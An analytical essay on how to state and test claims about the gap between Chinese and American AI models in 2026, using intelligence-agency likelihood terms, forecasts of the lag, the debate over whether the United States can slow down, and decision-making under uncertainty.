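American intelligence agencies have rules for stating uncertainty, and they adopted them after a costly mistake. Their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the Iraq War, expressed confidence in its judgements without explaining the basis for it, as the National Intelligence University recounts. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty. The resulting standards date from 2007, and ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* gives 2015 and 2023 as the years of later revisions. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

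The standards separate two things that people often confuse. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quality of the sources. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) assigns a range of probabilities to each likelihood term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
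| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a phrase such as "high confidence that it is unlikely" muddles the two.

In May 2025 Recorded Future judged that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind and that China was "unlikely" to sustainably surpass American leadership by 2030. If Recorded Future used these words as the intelligence agencies do, it put the chance that the lag was outside that range at 20 to 45 percent, and it gave the same odds that China would take a lasting lead. Many readers would have taken "unlikely" to mean that the chance was negligible. A number is clearer, such as the one in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, which reports that Chinese researchers put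 the chance of overtaking American companies within three to five years below 20 percent.

Unreleased models could make the real gap between American and Chinese AI larger or smaller than the measured one. In eWeek's report, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, suggests that the gap is larger because American companies hold back more of their best work. An analyst who finds Tang persuasive should raise the estimate, while one who can't tell which country is holding back more should keep the same estimate and report less confidence in it.

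### What a good claim includes

A claim about how far behind China is should have six parts. The table gives them for CAISI's eight-month figure.

| Part | "China is eight months behind" |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Time lag on nine benchmarks in five fields |
| Date | April 2026 |
| Models covered | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models |
| Source | CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department |
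| Range | About six to 11 months on Epoch AI's scores, depending on the rule |
| What would change it | A stronger Chinese release, different tests, or news of unreleased models |

The claim then becomes:

> In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on CAISI's tests as the best American models of eight months earlier. Other reasonable methods put the lag at about six to 11 months. The estimate covers only released models, and a stronger Chinese release or a different set of tests would change it.

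The revised wording drops "China" because another Chinese model released that week, Kimi K2.6, was closer to the frontier on Epoch's scores. A minister with ten seconds to speak could say "one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind last spring, give or take three".

Naming the quantity also protects a claim from false refutations. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only ten weeks later. But Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models at hacking, so its release didn't prove Amodei wrong. In June David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety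 debate* (2026). That estimate has a range and a date but no named ability or set of models, so it is hard to say what would refute it.

### Will the lag grow to nine months?

In late November 2026, news coverage shifted from China catching up to China falling behind. Ahmed's headline of 27 November warned that Chinese models may trail by "up to nine months". Two days later, Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reported that the American lead had grown from between three and six months to nine. Parekh cites an article in The Information about the "dire future" facing Chinese AI companies. That article is the most likely source of the nine-month figure, though the link is not certain.

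According to a Reuters report from the same week, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. This forecast is about release timing, but less frequent releases would also increase the average lag. Suppose a laboratory's new model is four months behind at release, and the lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. With a release every six months, the lag runs from four months to ten and averages seven, while with a release every 12 months, it runs from four to 16 and averages ten.

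That result is for a country with one laboratory. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's strength is its dozens of capable developers. If two equally good laboratories took turns, each releasing a model once a year, the country would still get a new model every six months and the average lag would return to seven months. Having several laboratories helps less when the same restrictions delay all of them. EconoTimes (2026), in *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, reports delays to the next models from Tencent and Z.ai, and expects the gap to widen if only American companies get Nvidia's newest chips.

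Chinese companies are also adapting. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips. If that model turns out well, the forecast will look much weaker.

As worded in the headline, the forecast could hardly turn out wrong, because "may" and "up to" are compatible with any lag from zero to nine months. Even nine months would be a small change on CAISI's measure, since CAISI had already found a lag of eight months in April. By Epoch's rule, Kimi K3 was four and a half months behind when it came out in mid-July. If no better Chinese model had followed, the lag would have reached nine months at the start of December just because time had passed.

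A version that someone could check would be:

> If the American restrictions of November 2026 stay in force, there is a roughly even chance that the best released Chinese model will be at least nine months behind the American frontier on average during 2027, by Epoch AI's rule. Confidence in this forecast is low because it relies on a few press reports and Chinese laboratories are still finding substitutes. A strong model trained on Chinese chips, or looser controls, would make a gap this large less likely.

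The even chance is a placeholder, and the forecaster should replace it with their own number. The point is that anyone could look up in January 2028 whether the forecast came true.

### The argument that America can't slow down

Estimates of the lag matter most in the debate over slowing AI development. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists about an argument that the journalist often hears:

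1. The United States must slow AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

The conclusion follows from the two claims about China and does not depend on the need to slow down. If all the statements are true, the United States has to slow down and can't. Thompson notes that many people who make this argument begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

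American companies are physically able to slow down, so the claim that they "can't" must mean that slowing down unilaterally would do too much harm. Whether that is true depends on how soon China would catch up and what it could do with a lead.

The present lag is only part of the answer. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say the better question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy.

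Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their pace. If Chinese laboratories could match the Americans' former pace on their own, they would catch up in 12 months. At three quarters of that pace they would need 24 months, and at half of it they would never catch up. Nobody knows which pace they could sustain. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation may matter a great deal and could be curbed, in which case the United States could slow down for longer.

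People also disagree about how much losing the lead would matter. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, meaning each country has reasons to race even though both might be better off if neither did. But Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it would be all over if the US lost AI to China. According to Sheehan, specialists in nuclear security find that hard to accept. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, says armed forces need years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield.

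Plans and speeches suggest that several Chinese laboratories want AGI, while the central government mostly pushes adoption. Thompson mentions a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder was still committed to AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe, but admits he is an outlier. This suggests that Chinese laboratories won't slow down of their own accord. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept an agreement that both sides could check. Chorzempa also says that the laboratories see themselves as fast followers, and followers may slow down when the leader does. American restrictions already seem to be slowing some of the laboratories.

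The best case for the argument is that a lead of some months is too short to risk. An outside observer can't see what a Chinese laboratory is withholding, so a secret programme might go unnoticed until it was too late. If a powerful AI gave one country a lasting advantage, the mistake could not be undone.

Opponents can reply that the argument defeats itself. If the United States is close to building an AI that nobody can control, it gains nothing by building it first. The American lead is valuable partly because it could allow time for safety work, and a country racing at full speed doesn't use that time. China also has far less computing power, with about 10 percent of the world's AI computing compared with about 70 percent for the United States, according to one estimate in EconoTimes.

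Opponents of the argument that "China won't slow down" have the better case when it is used to rule out any US slowdown. A pause much shorter than the US lead would probably leave the United States ahead, especially if it also restricted chips and distillation. The argument is much stronger against the United States slowing down alone for years. As a prediction about negotiations, "China won't slow down" has very little evidence for or against it.

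### Deciding without knowing the lag

Governments can act despite uncertainty about the lag, because for many decisions the best choice is the same however long the lag is. Imagine that an American model has just acquired a dangerous hacking skill, and that after some months a Chinese model that anyone can download will have it too. A government has to decide whether to repair the software in its hospitals now or wait for a better estimate of the lag, and whether to pause AI development for a year. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

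| Decision | Option | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Repair now | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Hospitals | Wait | 10 | 40 | 65 |
| Development | Pause for a year | −40 | 5 | 40 |
| Development | Don't pause | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The government should start repairing the software now, because that is the best choice at every lag, and paying for a better estimate first would waste money. Pausing is best only if the lag is 12 months. If the three lags are equally likely, pausing is worth about 2 points on average, compared with 10 for carrying on. If the government could learn the true lag first, it would pause only when the lag was 12 months and would average 20 points. Better research on the lag is therefore worth up to 10 points when deciding whether to pause.

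The payoffs matter as much as the lag. Someone who thinks that not pausing risks disaster might score it at −50 instead of 10, which would make pausing the best choice at any lag. Two people can therefore agree about China and still disagree about whether to pause. They would do better to argue about the dangers of AI than about whether the lag is a month longer.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) applies a similar method to a real decision. It examines what would happen to the United States under three approaches to technology controls: deal-making, strict enforcement, and a more likely course between the two.

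Careful researchers probably do lose influence in the short run to people who sound certain. "Already over" makes a better headline than a complaint about Pentagon management, and some China researchers say that editors push them towards stronger claims. But researchers can be brief and still give the range, and they can be firm where the evidence is firm. For example, they need not hedge the statement that the best released American models were ahead throughout 2026. Overclaiming can also reduce their influence later, because once a warning has proved wrong, the next one from the same person will carry less weight, even if it is correct.

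### Overestimating and underestimating China

Overestimating China can lead a government to drop useful safety rules or pay for weapons and subsidies it doesn't need. American politicians often invoke Chinese technology to win votes or support for a bill, according to ChinaFile's *The U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, an interview with Ding. The interview's introduction describes the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, as partly motivated by competition with China. A law may still be worth having if its supporters exaggerated the threat, but they should then be able to defend it on other grounds.

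Underestimating China can leave a government unprepared. Hospitals may not be ready for hacking tools that arrive six months earlier than expected, and officials who think export controls have settled the matter may stop looking for smuggled chips. Whether it is worse to underestimate China or overestimate it depends on the decision. Software defenders should plan for a short lag, because preparing too early does little harm. A government choosing between two irreversible policies can't just assume the worst about China, because the policy that is safer if China is close may be more dangerous if China is far behind.

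People can also use doubt selectively. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with those rivals, while Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell more chips to China. Either company could truthfully call the other's figures uncertain. Similarly, supporters of a slowdown can question every sign of Chinese strength, and opponents can answer every sign of weakness by suggesting that China is hiding something.

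One way to catch selective doubt is to ask whether a critic would raise the same objection to a result they liked. Someone who dismisses an estimate of a four-month lag because testers can't see unreleased models should be just as doubtful about an estimate of nine months.
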